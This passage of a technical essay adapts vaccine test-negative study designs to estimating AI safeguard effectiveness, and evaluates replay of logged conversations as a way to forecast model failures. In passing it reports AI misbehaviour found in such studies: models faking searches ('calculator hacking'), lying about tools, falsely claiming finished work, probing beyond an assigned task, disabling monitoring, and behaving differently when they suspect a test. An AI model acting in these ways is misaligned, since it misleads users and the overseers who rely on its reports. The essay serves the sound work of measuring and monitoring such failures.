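The group sizes, the testing probabilities and the risk of the other illness all cancel, leaving the ratio of the two risks. If vaccinated people are twice as likely to get tested, for example, vaccinated cases and vaccinated controls both double in number, so the odds ratio stays the same.

The notation contains two implicit assumptions. First, the risk $s$ of the other illness is the same for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so the vaccine must not affect that illness. Second, the chance of getting tested may depend on vaccination but not on which illness a person has. If vaccinated people with COVID-19 were half as likely to get tested as vaccinated people with influenza, and unvaccinated people were equally likely to get tested with either illness, the odds ratio would be half the true risk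 ratio.

### Choosing controls for a safeguard

No one appears to have published a test-negative or case-control study of AI refusals, so using the design for safeguards is only a proposal. The closest published work, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026), takes a different epidemiological approach. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 AI agents the same 18 tasks in a virtual environment and logged every action. Once an agent had opened a file that its task didn't need, its odds of probing outside its assignment were 1.96 times as high (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). The study is evidence that epidemiological methods can work on AI logs, but its log was complete and gave every denominator, so it doesn't test whether missing attempts cancel out.

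One option is to use refusals as controls. The cases are then detected failures, and the controls are detected refusals of similar attempts. Write 1 for the new safeguard and 0 for the old one. Let $n$ be the number of attempts, $f$ the failure rate per attempt, $d$ the chance that the operator detects a failure, and $c$ the chance that it detects a refusal. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{n_1 f_1 d_1 \,/\, n_1 (1-f_1)\, c_1}{n_0 f_0 d_0 \,/\, n_0 (1-f_0)\, c_0} = \frac{f_1/(1-f_1)}{f_0/(1-f_0)} \times \frac{d_1/c_1}{d_0/c_0}.$$

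The numbers of attempts cancel, but the detection chances cancel only if the ratio of $d$ to $c$ is the same under both safeguards. A new filter can easily change that ratio, because it logs every request it blocks, whereas the operator has to search for refusals that the model wrote. Suppose the operator used to detect half of all refusals and the filter's log raises that to 90%. Even if the filter blocked only requests that the model would have refused anyway, and so prevented no failures, the odds ratio would be 0.56 and the filter would look 44% effective.

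The controls must also be attempts that could plausibly have succeeded. In an earlier example, bored users sent the invented service 16,000 crude requests, and it refused them all. Counting those refusals as controls would make an unchanged safeguard look 37% effective.

The other option is to use failures of a different kind as controls. The cases are detected failures in the category that the new safeguard covers, and the controls are detected failures in a category that it doesn't affect. With $a$ for the covered category and $b$ for the control category, and with the same failure rate in category $b$ throughout, the odds ratio is

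$$\frac{f_{1a}}{f_{0a}} \times \frac{n_{1a}/n_{1b}}{n_{0a}/n_{0b}} \times \frac{d_{1a}/d_{1b}}{d_{0a}/d_{0b}}.$$

The first factor is the risk ratio the operator wants. The second is 1 if the mix of attempts between the two categories hasn't changed, and the third is 1 if detection has changed by the same factor in both. A fall in traffic or a weakening of the detectors doesn't affect the result if it is proportionally the same in both categories.

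This option is closer to the vaccine design, because a patient who tests negative has a different illness, not a prevented case of the same one. *Identification and estimation of vaccine effectiveness in the test-negative design under equi-confounding* (Boyer, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends control illnesses that spread in a similar way and cause similar symptoms, but that the vaccine can't prevent. Pneumococcal vaccines protect against some strains of a bacterium but not others, and infections with the uncovered strains are particularly good controls because they meet all three requirements.

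For the fraud filter, the control category could be requests for forged documents, if similar people make both kinds of request. But the more a control category resembles fraud scripts, the more likely the filter is to block some of its requests too, and the more likely users who can't get one kind of help are to ask for the other.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented service counts its confirmed failures in both categories for a month before and a month after it adds the fraud filter.

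| | With the new filter | Before the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-script failures (cases) | 40 | 160 |
| Forged-document failures (controls) | 300 | 400 |

The odds ratio is (40/300) / (160/400), or 0.33, so the estimated effectiveness is 67%. The raw fraud-script counts alone would give 75%. Forged-document failures fell by a quarter even though the filter doesn't apply to them, which suggests that traffic or detection fell by about a quarter for some other reason. Fraud-script failures would then have dropped from 160 to 120 without the filter, so only the drop from 120 to 40 counts as the filter's effect.

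The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the four counts' reciprocals:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{160} + \tfrac{1}{300} + \tfrac{1}{400}} \approx 0.19.$$

This gives a 95% interval of 51% to 77% for the effectiveness. The 40 cases under the new filter account for two thirds of the variance, so collecting more controls would hardly narrow the interval.

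The interval accounts only for chance. Suppose the filter also halves the share of fraud-script failures that the operator detects. The 40 detected failures would then have been 80 at the old detection rate, so the true risk ratio is 0.67 and the filter prevents only 33% of failures. This could well happen if the filter and the detector rely on the same classifier, because failures that get past one are likely to get past the other. A judge whose error rates differ between the two months would bias the result in the same way.

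The operator can show how much depends on detection by dividing the odds ratio by a range of assumed changes.

| Detection of fraud-script failures, relative to before | Risk ratio | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 67% |
| 80% as good | 0.42 | 58% |
| Half as good | 0.67 | 33% |
| A third as good | 1.00 | 0% |

Boyer and colleagues recommend the same kind of sensitivity analysis for vaccines. Planting known failures can show which row is most realistic. After the change, however, the operator should test its detectors only on planted failures that the new filter lets through, because those the filter would have blocked are probably easier to detect than the real failures that remain.

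### When the odds ratio exaggerates the effect

Using refusals as controls gives an odds ratio even if detection is perfect. Each failure that the safeguard prevents becomes a refusal, which removes a case and adds a control, so the odds ratio counts the change twice. This makes little difference when failures are fairly rare. For example, if the failure rate per attempt falls from 14% to 12%, the risk ratio is 0.86 and the odds ratio is 0.84.

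The gap is much wider where most attempts succeed. In the invented service's low-score turns, refusals fail on 75% of attempts. A safeguard that cut this to 50% would prevent a third of the failures. But it would cut the odds of failure from 3:1 to 1:1, an odds ratio of 0.33, so it would appear to prevent two thirds of them.

An operator that knows the old failure rate $f_0$ can convert the odds ratio (OR) to a risk ratio:

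$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{OR}}{1 - f_0 + f_0 \times \text{OR}}.$$

The operator can also avoid the problem by drawing its controls from all recognised attempts, including failures. An attempt then stays in the control pool even if its failure is prevented, and the odds ratio equals the risk ratio if the operator recognises failed and refused attempts equally well. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* (Yu and Jewell, 2025) describes a similar rule for vaccine studies, in which researchers must not exclude a control because the same person tests positive at another time in the study.

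When the controls are failures in another category, the formula gives the risk ratio directly, however common failures are, because a failure that the safeguard prevents doesn't become a control.

### From a relative effect to a failure rate

A risk ratio of 0.33 could mean that the failure rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from 0.3% to 0.1%. We can't tell which from the four counts, because the numbers of attempts, which we would need to calculate the rates, have cancelled out.

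One absolute failure rate from a probability sample is enough to convert a ratio into absolute rates. Suppose a sample from before the change found a failure rate of 14% for fraud-script requests, with a 95% interval of 9% to 19%. Multiplying 14% by 0.33 gives a new failure rate of 4.7%, and combining the uncertainty in the two numbers gives an interval of about 2.8% to 7.8%. If the 0.33 had come from a study with refusals as controls, the operator would have to multiply the odds of 0.14 to 0.86 by 0.33 instead, which gives a new rate of 5.1%.

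The operator should usually take the probability sample while the weaker safeguard is in place. Lower failure rates take more labels to measure, so the old 14% rate requires about a third as many labelled attempts as the new 4.7% rate.

The comparison can use failures found by any detectors the operator already runs. Customers with zero data retention could contribute by sending only their confirmed counts.

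### How well the design matched randomised trials

Andrews and colleagues checked the design on ten groups of participants, one of which was the Moderna data. The groups had 12,157 participants in all, from 16 countries. Agreement between the test-negative estimates and the trial results was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.96. The test-negative estimates were less precise, with variances two to three times as large as in the trials.

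The test-negative estimates were poor where there were few events. In one group with 36 cases and about 20 controls, the trial estimate was that the vaccine prevented 31% of illness. The test-negative estimates ranged from −28% to −199%, which would mean the vaccine increased illness, and had very wide intervals. An operator comparing rare, severe failures could easily have counts this small.

Andrews and colleagues also checked whether the vaccines affected the control illnesses. They found no clear effect in nine of the ten groups, but Moderna's vaccine appeared to prevent 15.5% of illnesses other than COVID-19. An effect of that size barely changes the estimate for a very good vaccine, since one that prevented 93.2% of COVID-19 would still appear 92.0% effective. It changes the estimate more for a weaker intervention. If the fraud filter truly prevented 67% of fraud-script failures and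 also prevented 15.5% of forged-document failures, it would appear 61% effective.

That 15.5% may partly reflect testing errors. Unvaccinated people had far more COVID-19, so false-negative tests would have misclassified more of them as having other illnesses. A second study of the Moderna trial supports this explanation. In *Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections*, Ashby, Follmann and colleagues (2025) counted only illnesses for which a laboratory test had identified one of 20 other pathogens, and the vaccine had a negligible effect on those. An operator should likewise confirm that each control is a forged-document failure. If it used every failure that its judge had not labelled as fraud, some controls would be mislabelled cases.

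The trials also had a version of the detection problem, because Moderna's vaccine reduces the amount of virus in people who still get infected, which can make their infections harder to detect. When Andrews and colleagues picked one test at random from each illness, instead of counting any positive test, they counted 46% fewer vaccinated cases but only 22% fewer unvaccinated ones. The estimated effectiveness rose to 94.0%. This change looks small only because the vaccine worked so well; the estimated risk ratio fell by about a fifth.

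However, this check did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is correcting for differences between groups. The trials assigned vaccines at random, didn't tell participants which injection they had received, and instructed everyone to report symptoms, so the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups were alike in their risks and in their readiness to get tested. The close agreement shows only that the arithmetic works and that the control illnesses were suitable. An operator that turns on a filter for selected accounts, or for everybody on the same day, instead of assigning it at random, will be comparing groups that differ.

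### What has to be equal

Boyer and colleagues worked out when the design corrects for unmeasured differences between the groups. The differences must affect cases and controls equally. The table gives their conditions and a counterpart for the fraud filter.

| Condition for a vaccine | Counterpart for the fraud filter |
|---|---|
| Each person's outcome is the one that follows from their actual vaccination status | The log records which filter was running when the user got the response |
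| The vaccine doesn't change how often people test negative with symptoms | The filter doesn't change how many forged-document failures happen or how many the operator detects |
| Unmeasured differences change the risk of both illnesses by the same factor | Apart from the filter's effect, failures in both categories rise or fall by the same factor |
| Unmeasured differences change the chance of a test by the same factor for both illnesses | Detection rises or falls by the same factor in both categories |
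| Every kind of vaccinated case has comparable unvaccinated cases and comparable controls | Every kind of account in the comparison has cases before and after the change, and controls to match |

The estimate can still be correct if both conditions about equal factors fail and the errors cancel, but an operator has no reason to expect that. When all the conditions hold, the odds ratio gives the effect among vaccinated people. For a safeguard, this is the effect on the traffic it handled. If the operator turned on the filter only for high-risk accounts, the result might not apply to other accounts.

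Boyer and colleagues tested the conditions in simulated populations of 15,000 people. When an unmeasured trait affected both illnesses equally, the test-negative estimate was correct, while a standard analysis that included untested people but did not adjust for the trait was biased. The test-negative estimate became biased when the trait affected one illness, or testing for it, more than the other. Vaccination could change people's willingness to get tested without biasing the estimated protection against symptomatic illness, but only if the change was equal for both illnesses, unlike the halved detection in the worked example.

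In one of the paper's examples of how the conditions fail, people who get a COVID-19 vaccine often get an influenza vaccine too, which reduces the number of influenza patients among the vaccinated controls. Operators of AI services similarly tend to release several changes at once. Suppose the release that added the fraud filter also improved the filter for forged documents, and this improvement caused the whole fall from 400 to 300 controls. Traffic and detection would then have stayed the same, and the raw figure of 75% would have been right. The operator needs a list of every change to either category, and should choose another control category if the list includes a change to the current one.

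Home tests cause a different problem, because people who already know their result may be more or less likely to go to a clinic. Chatbot users always know whether they got an answer, and those who were refused are more likely to complain. If an operator collected its refusals from user complaints, a new safeguard that refused more bluntly would draw more complaints and so add more controls, which would make the safeguard look better than it was.

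Vaccine researchers often discard illnesses from the first weeks after vaccination, before protection has built up. This can bias the estimate, because unvaccinated people have no matching period to discard. Boyer and colleagues show that the bias cancels if researchers discard positive and negative tests alike and the illnesses behind them follow parallel trends. An operator could likewise discard the first week after a launch, while it fixes faults in the new filter, as long as it drops cases and controls from the same days.

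The log may also omit which safeguard applied. Andrews, van der Laan and Gilbert (2026), in *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation of vaccine effectiveness and immune correlates*, warn that leaving out people with unknown vaccination status can bias the result if they differ from the others. Their method can handle the gaps if the missing records are unrelated to vaccination among people with the same test result and recorded characteristics. That condition would be doubtful if a service's new filter saved its version number and the old one often didn't.

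### Repeated attempts and banned users

Even with perfect controls, the odds ratio can understate protection when people face the same risk many times. Suppose a vaccine halves the chance of infection at each exposure, and that anyone who gets infected is then immune for the season. Unvaccinated people get infected sooner and drop out of the group at risk, while vaccinated people gradually catch up. If $\lambda$ is the infection rate among unvaccinated people who are still at risk, the ratio of the shares infected by time $t$ is

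$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t/2}}{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

The ratio starts at 0.5. By the time 63% of unvaccinated people have been infected, it has risen to 0.62, so the apparent effectiveness has fallen from 50% to 38% even though the vaccine's protection has not changed. The ratio would stay at 0.5 if the vaccine protected half its recipients completely and did nothing for the rest. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind of protection a vaccine gives.

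The same thing happens when an operator counts users instead of attempts. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance of failure on each attempt, from 20% to 10%, and every attempting user tries ten times, with the same chance each time. The share of these users who succeed at least once falls from 89% to 65%, a relative reduction of only 27%.

Bans make the comparison harder because they remove the most persistent users. These users soon get forbidden help under a weak safeguard, and the operator bans many of them. They fail more often under a strong safeguard, so they stay longer. After a few months, persistent users make up more of the accounts under the strong safeguard, and its advantage appears to shrink. Vaccine researchers call this depletion of susceptibles, and it can make a vaccine's protection seem to fade faster than it does.

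To remove this bias, Ashby and colleagues used infections that the vaccine can't prevent to measure each person's changing risk. Their model gives each person an unknown risk level that multiplies their rates of both COVID-19 and these other infections. Because the risk level multiplies both rates equally, it doesn't affect the chance that a given infection is COVID-19. They applied the method to people in the Moderna trial who had chosen whether and when to get a booster. The results suggested that the booster was more effective against the Omicron variant, and protected people for longer, than a standard analysis had indicated.

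An operator could do the same with accounts. For each failure an account has in either category, the operator would record the category and whether the new filter was on. An account's persistence would cancel out if it raised both kinds of failure by the same factor. The operator can partly check this assumption. In the Moderna trial, people who caught one of the irrelevant infections had three times the odds of catching COVID-19, which suggests that the two shared causes. If users who ask for forged documents are no more likely than others to ask for fraud scripts, forged documents are probably a poor control.

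### Failures found in different ways

The original test-negative studies enrolled only people with symptoms, but during the COVID-19 pandemic many people got tested for work, for travel or because of contact with a known case. *Test-negative designs with various reasons for testing* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of face masks in which people with symptoms made up 36.4% of participants, 77.9% of the positive tests and 16.7% of the negative tests.

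Pooling such tests can give a badly wrong answer. Yu and colleagues construct an example in which a vaccine prevents 39% of infections, but the pooled estimate of its effectiveness is −2%. Some people in the example get tested for symptoms and others through compulsory screening, which covers more of the vaccinated than the unvaccinated. A third route picks up only vaccinated people who are infected.

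The error can also make a vaccine look more effective than it is. Yu and Jewell simulated a study that combined patients with symptoms and contacts of known cases. The true risk ratio was 0.80 in both groups, but the pooled odds ratio averaged 0.67, so a vaccine that prevented 20% of infections appeared to prevent 33%. This is partly because 60% of the unvaccinated contacts were infected, and an odds ratio exaggerates the effect when the outcome is that common.

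Operators also find failures by several routes. A classifier flags some, much as symptoms lead patients to a clinic. Random audits find others, as compulsory screening does for disease. Staff also confirm one failure and then read the rest of that account's conversations, which is similar to contact tracing.

Suppose the invented service starts investigating accounts this way in the month it launches the fraud filter, and finds another 50 cases and 50 controls. The counts under the new filter rise to 90 cases and 350 controls, while the earlier month's counts stay at 160 and 400. The pooled odds ratio is 0.64, and the filter's apparent effectiveness drops from 67% to 36% because the staff searched harder.

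The remedy in both papers is to analyse each route separately. An operator should therefore record how it found each failure and calculate one ratio per route. If the operator can recognise the attempts in a random audit, the audit gives a failure rate for each safeguard directly and needs no controls. For every other route, the operator needs controls found by that route.

Yu and Jewell then combine the routes if a statistical test finds no difference between the routes' results, but such a test often misses real differences when counts are small. In their simulations with 200 people in each comparison group, the test detected the difference between risk ratios of 1.0 and 0.6 in 64% of runs, and the difference between 1.0 and 0.8 in only 16%.

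## Replaying logged conversations through another model

The fraud-filter comparison needed a month of live traffic under each safeguard. With replay, an operator can compare two models before releasing the second one. The operator takes a logged conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a model generate a new response.

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep each message and the conversation before it, and discard the rest. The candidate model then responds to each message in conditions as close as possible to the real service. The researchers search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, finalise the judge's instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. If the company releases the model, they apply the same judge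 to its real traffic and compare the observed rates with the forecast.

A replay that leaves out the service's filters measures only the model, as the forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) do. To estimate the failure rate of the whole system, the operator has to run the filters on the replayed turns too. The operator should also include the attempts that the old input filter blocked. No model answered them at the time, but both models can answer them now if the log contains the requests.

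### Two models, the same attempts

Suppose the invented service has identified its 32,000 attempts. It draws 2,000 of them at random and replays each through both its current model and a candidate model.

| | New model fails | New model doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model fails | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Old model doesn't fail | 60 | 1,660 | 1,720 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

The old model fails on 14% of attempts and the new one on 8%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The difference comes entirely from the 240 attempts on which the models disagree. With $b$ attempts that fail only under the old model, $c$ that fail only under the new one, and $n$ attempts in all, the standard error of the difference is

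$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{180 + 60 - 7.2}}{2{,}000} \approx 0.0076,$$

or about 0.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 7.5 points.

If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 2,000 attempts, the standard error would have been about 1.0 point, and matching the paired result would have taken about 3,300 attempts per model. Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same attempts. Both models failed on 100 attempts. If their failures were unrelated, both would have failed on only about 22, and pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

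Pairing also removes differences in traffic, since both models receive the same requests. But if the judge's error rates differ between the two models, they will distort a paired comparison as much as an unpaired one.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released GPT-6 Astra, though it was looking for serious misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, not for refusal failures. It replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, through both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. The standard error of that 39-flag difference depends on how many tasks were flagged under both models. It would be about 10 flags with no overlap and about 6 with as much overlap as possible. The difference is large compared with chance either way, but the overlap could determine whether a smaller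 difference is distinguishable from chance. An operator should therefore publish the number of tasks flagged under both models, under each model alone, and under neither.

The statistical test should use the pairing too. For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of responses as separate samples. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so as many as one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. Two forbidden-content categories changed significantly by this test, with sexual content rising by 40% and poor responses to users in mental distress falling by about 40%.

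### How well replay forecast real traffic

Williams and colleagues checked replay against about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 11 categories of forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and 9 categories of misaligned actions, such as lying about using a tool. They measured every rate as a prevalence per 100,000 turns, so the study doesn't test forecasts of the failure rate per attempt.

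The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Those outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after release. The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One extrapolated from OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, which cover only nine of the forbidden-content categories. The other assumed that each category's rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

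| Test | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, 13 large changes, three releases | 12 right | Difficult prompts: 7 right |
| Direction of change, 14 small changes, three releases | 8 right | Difficult prompts: 9 right |
| Closer to the real rate, 11 large changes, GPT-5.4 | 8 | Previous rate: 3 |
| Closer to the real rate, 9 small changes, GPT-5.4 | 3 | Previous rate: 6 |

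A large change here means a change by a factor of at least 1.5. The first row, which gives the earlier figures of 92% and 54% as counts, somewhat exaggerates the advantage of replay. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were in extremism, where no model had failed on any test prompt. The test therefore predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The third row favours replay by construction, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least 1.5 times in a category that changed by that much. An operator also can't know before the release which categories will change.

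Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are a hundred times as common as others under every model, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the study's published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

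The main preregistered test compared replay with the previous rate across all categories and found no gain from replay (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 forbidden-content categories, which are the closest to refusal failures, replay did better in seven, but it did worse by larger margins on harassment and emotional reliance, which cancelled the gains almost exactly.

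Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In the second set, forecasts from replay were clearly more accurate than those from difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but not clearly more accurate than those from the previous rate (p = 0.20).

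After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two of their own mistakes. One had weakened the estimates from difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 when it was 268. Correcting them changed the two p-values to 0.047 and 0.66. Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, which makes them easier to trust. The researchers say the method's remaining advantage over difficult prompts is no longer confirmatory.

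The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of 1.5 times according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study. For a real rate of 10, that would typically mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were far larger. GPT-5.4 showed "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, 21 times as often as forecast (35.2 per 100,000 turns against 1.7). Calculator hacking was also the only new behaviour the study succeeded in finding. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed responses would have revealed it before that model's release.

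These errors measure the difference between two sets of labels from the same judge, one for the replayed responses and one for the real ones, so the judge's mistakes affected both the forecast and the outcome. If 71% of its flags were wrong, as in the invented service, a forecast could match the outcome exactly even though most of the flags in both were false. Both the forecasts and the outcomes also excluded the business, API and temporary conversations mentioned earlier, as well as every user who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study therefore can't show how well replay would predict failures among those users.

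OpenAI also doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The invented service's rate of 50 grave failures in 10,000,000 turns is exactly at that limit.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users' conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running one more replay after GPT-5.4 came out, in which GPT-5.4 responded again to its own users' conversations. In general,

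$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{new model, new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{new model, new conversations}}{\text{new model, old conversations}},$$

where the last three quantities in the fractions on the right that name a model are replayed rates, and the last of them is the forecast itself. The first factor on the right is the error from the replay environment, and the second is the error from the change in conversations.

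Suppose the invented service forecasts 30 failures per 100,000 turns and later observes 45. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives 36. The change in conversations therefore raised the rate by a factor of 1.2, and the environment raised it by a further factor of 1.25, for a total error of 1.5. The two effects can also offset each other, so the total error can be small even when each effect is large.

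For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. The error from changed conversations might also shrink if the operator replays only the most recent traffic, since rates can vary considerably within a single deployment.

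An operator can check its replay environment before the release by replaying the old model's conversations through that same model and comparing the results with the log. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the forbidden-content errors were small enough to be due to chance, but several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were not.

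That check also shows why the operator should compare the new model's replay with the old model's replay, not with the log. Suppose the old model fails on 14% of attempts in the log but 11% in replay, and the new model fails on 8% in replay. The new model appears to prevent 43% of failures when compared with the logged rate, but 27% when compared with the replayed rate. The second figure is right if the replay environment lowers both models' rates by the same factor. OpenAI compared its GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 replays in this way.

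Improving the environment can, however, make earlier forecasts harder to check. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its replay system so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Keeping the old version running until the outcomes are known would help an operator build a track record.

### Replaying agents that use tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model works with files, websites or other software. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files it needs may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the operator is trying to forecast.

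Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra materials. When the simulator had all of them, the error rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the Astra replays, the error rate was 42.6%.

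A model that recognises a replay as a test may behave better than it would with real users. This didn't appear to be a serious problem in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

The newer coding replays are less reassuring, because OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding every task in which either model showed such signs barely changed the result, from 53% fewer serious flags for Astra to 57% fewer. But this doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in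 November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so operators will need to repeat the check with each new model.

### Prompts on which the old model failed

Replaying only the conversations in which the old model failed makes almost any new model look better, partly through luck. The appeal of using these conversations is that every one of them is a known attempt.

Suppose 240 of the 2,000 attempts are hard, and the old model fails on each with probability 80%. The other 1,760 are easy, and it fails on each with probability 5%. It then fails on about 192 hard attempts and 88 easy ones, or 280 in all. If the operator replays those 280 through the same model, it will fail on about 158 of them, or 56%. The model appears to have eliminated 44% of its failures even though it hasn't changed, because many of the replayed attempts were easy ones on which it had failed by chance,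 and it will fail on few of those again.

Replaying the conversations through the old model as well as the new one removes this part of the bias. Both models generate new responses to the same attempts, so an unchanged model scores about 56% both times and shows no improvement.

Replaying the old model's failures through both models still favors the new one if the models have different weaknesses. Suppose each model consistently fails on 280 of the 2,000 attempts, but only 100 of those attempts are common to both. The models are equally good overall. On the old model's 280 failures, however many times the operator replays them, the old model fails every time and the new one fails on only 36%, because the set leaves out the 180 attempts on which only the new model fails. A random sample of all attempts avoids this bias, as does a set that includes both models' failures.

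OpenAI's published tests show how this selection arises. For one set of tests on Astra, OpenAI used attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The two older models in the comparison refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how it obtained the prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This checks whether Astra had only learned one attacker's patterns, but it doesn't correct for the prompts having been chosen against the older models.

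Difficult prompts may have a problem besides how they were selected. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on OpenAI's difficult prompts fell in all eight of the categories that had any, although real failure rates rose in three of them. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the difficult prompts rose in all eight categories, although real rates fell in four. Results on these prompts seem to reflect some general change in the model that doesn't show up in ordinary traffic.

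### Users who would have reacted differently

Even a random sample of logged conversations reflects the old model's behaviour, because users may have reworded requests it refused or asked for more after it helped. Replay changes the model's next response, but it can't change the earlier messages or show what the user would have written afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 users each make one attempt. The old model gives forbidden help to 200 of them and refuses the other 800, half of whom try once more. The log then holds 1,400 attempts. In replay, the new model fails on 10% of these, or 140. But the new model explains its refusals, so 80% of refused users try again instead of 50%. It refuses 900 users, who make 720 further attempts, so the real total is 1,720 attempts and, at the same 10% rate, 172 failures. Replay gave the correct failure rate per attempt but underestimated the number of failures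 by 19%.

The rate per attempt can be wrong too. The explanations might help users reword their requests more effectively. A logged conversation may also contain two refusals by the old model before the replayed message, and a new model with those refusals in its context may be more likely to refuse than if it had written both earlier responses itself.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. Their separation of errors also suggests that users' reactions to a new model have a limited effect. Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's own, which included users' reactions to GPT-5.4, never changed a rate by more than about 2.5 times. But both results come from successive models from one company and describe ChatGPT's ordinary traffic as a whole, in which few people persistently seek forbidden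 help. A new model that refuses very differently could change users' behaviour more.

Alternatively, another model can play the user and react to each response. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and judges every response in the conversation instead of only the last. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate failure rates in real use. An operator could instead base its simulated users on how people in the log react to refusals, but it would need live traffic to check how well they imitate real users.

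### Replay for outsiders

People outside an AI company usually can't get its logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations, in which users had talked to the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each generate a new final response, and compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

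Estimates from replayed WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They can therefore help show which failures are common and which are rare, but they are a weak guide to whether a new model is safer than the last.

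Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measured 10 failures per 100,000 turns could therefore conclude only that the real rate was probably between 1 and 110. Within a category, the models' ranking by WildChat rate again matched their ranking by real rate better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.57.

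Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agents, and they include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. WildChat is a poor source of data on such behaviour, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

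Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger set of models, the error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Errors grew most, about threefold, for predictions of how often a model conceals its uncertainty. Hiding the reasoning shouldn't matter for refusal failures, because OpenAI's judges didn't use it to label forbidden content.

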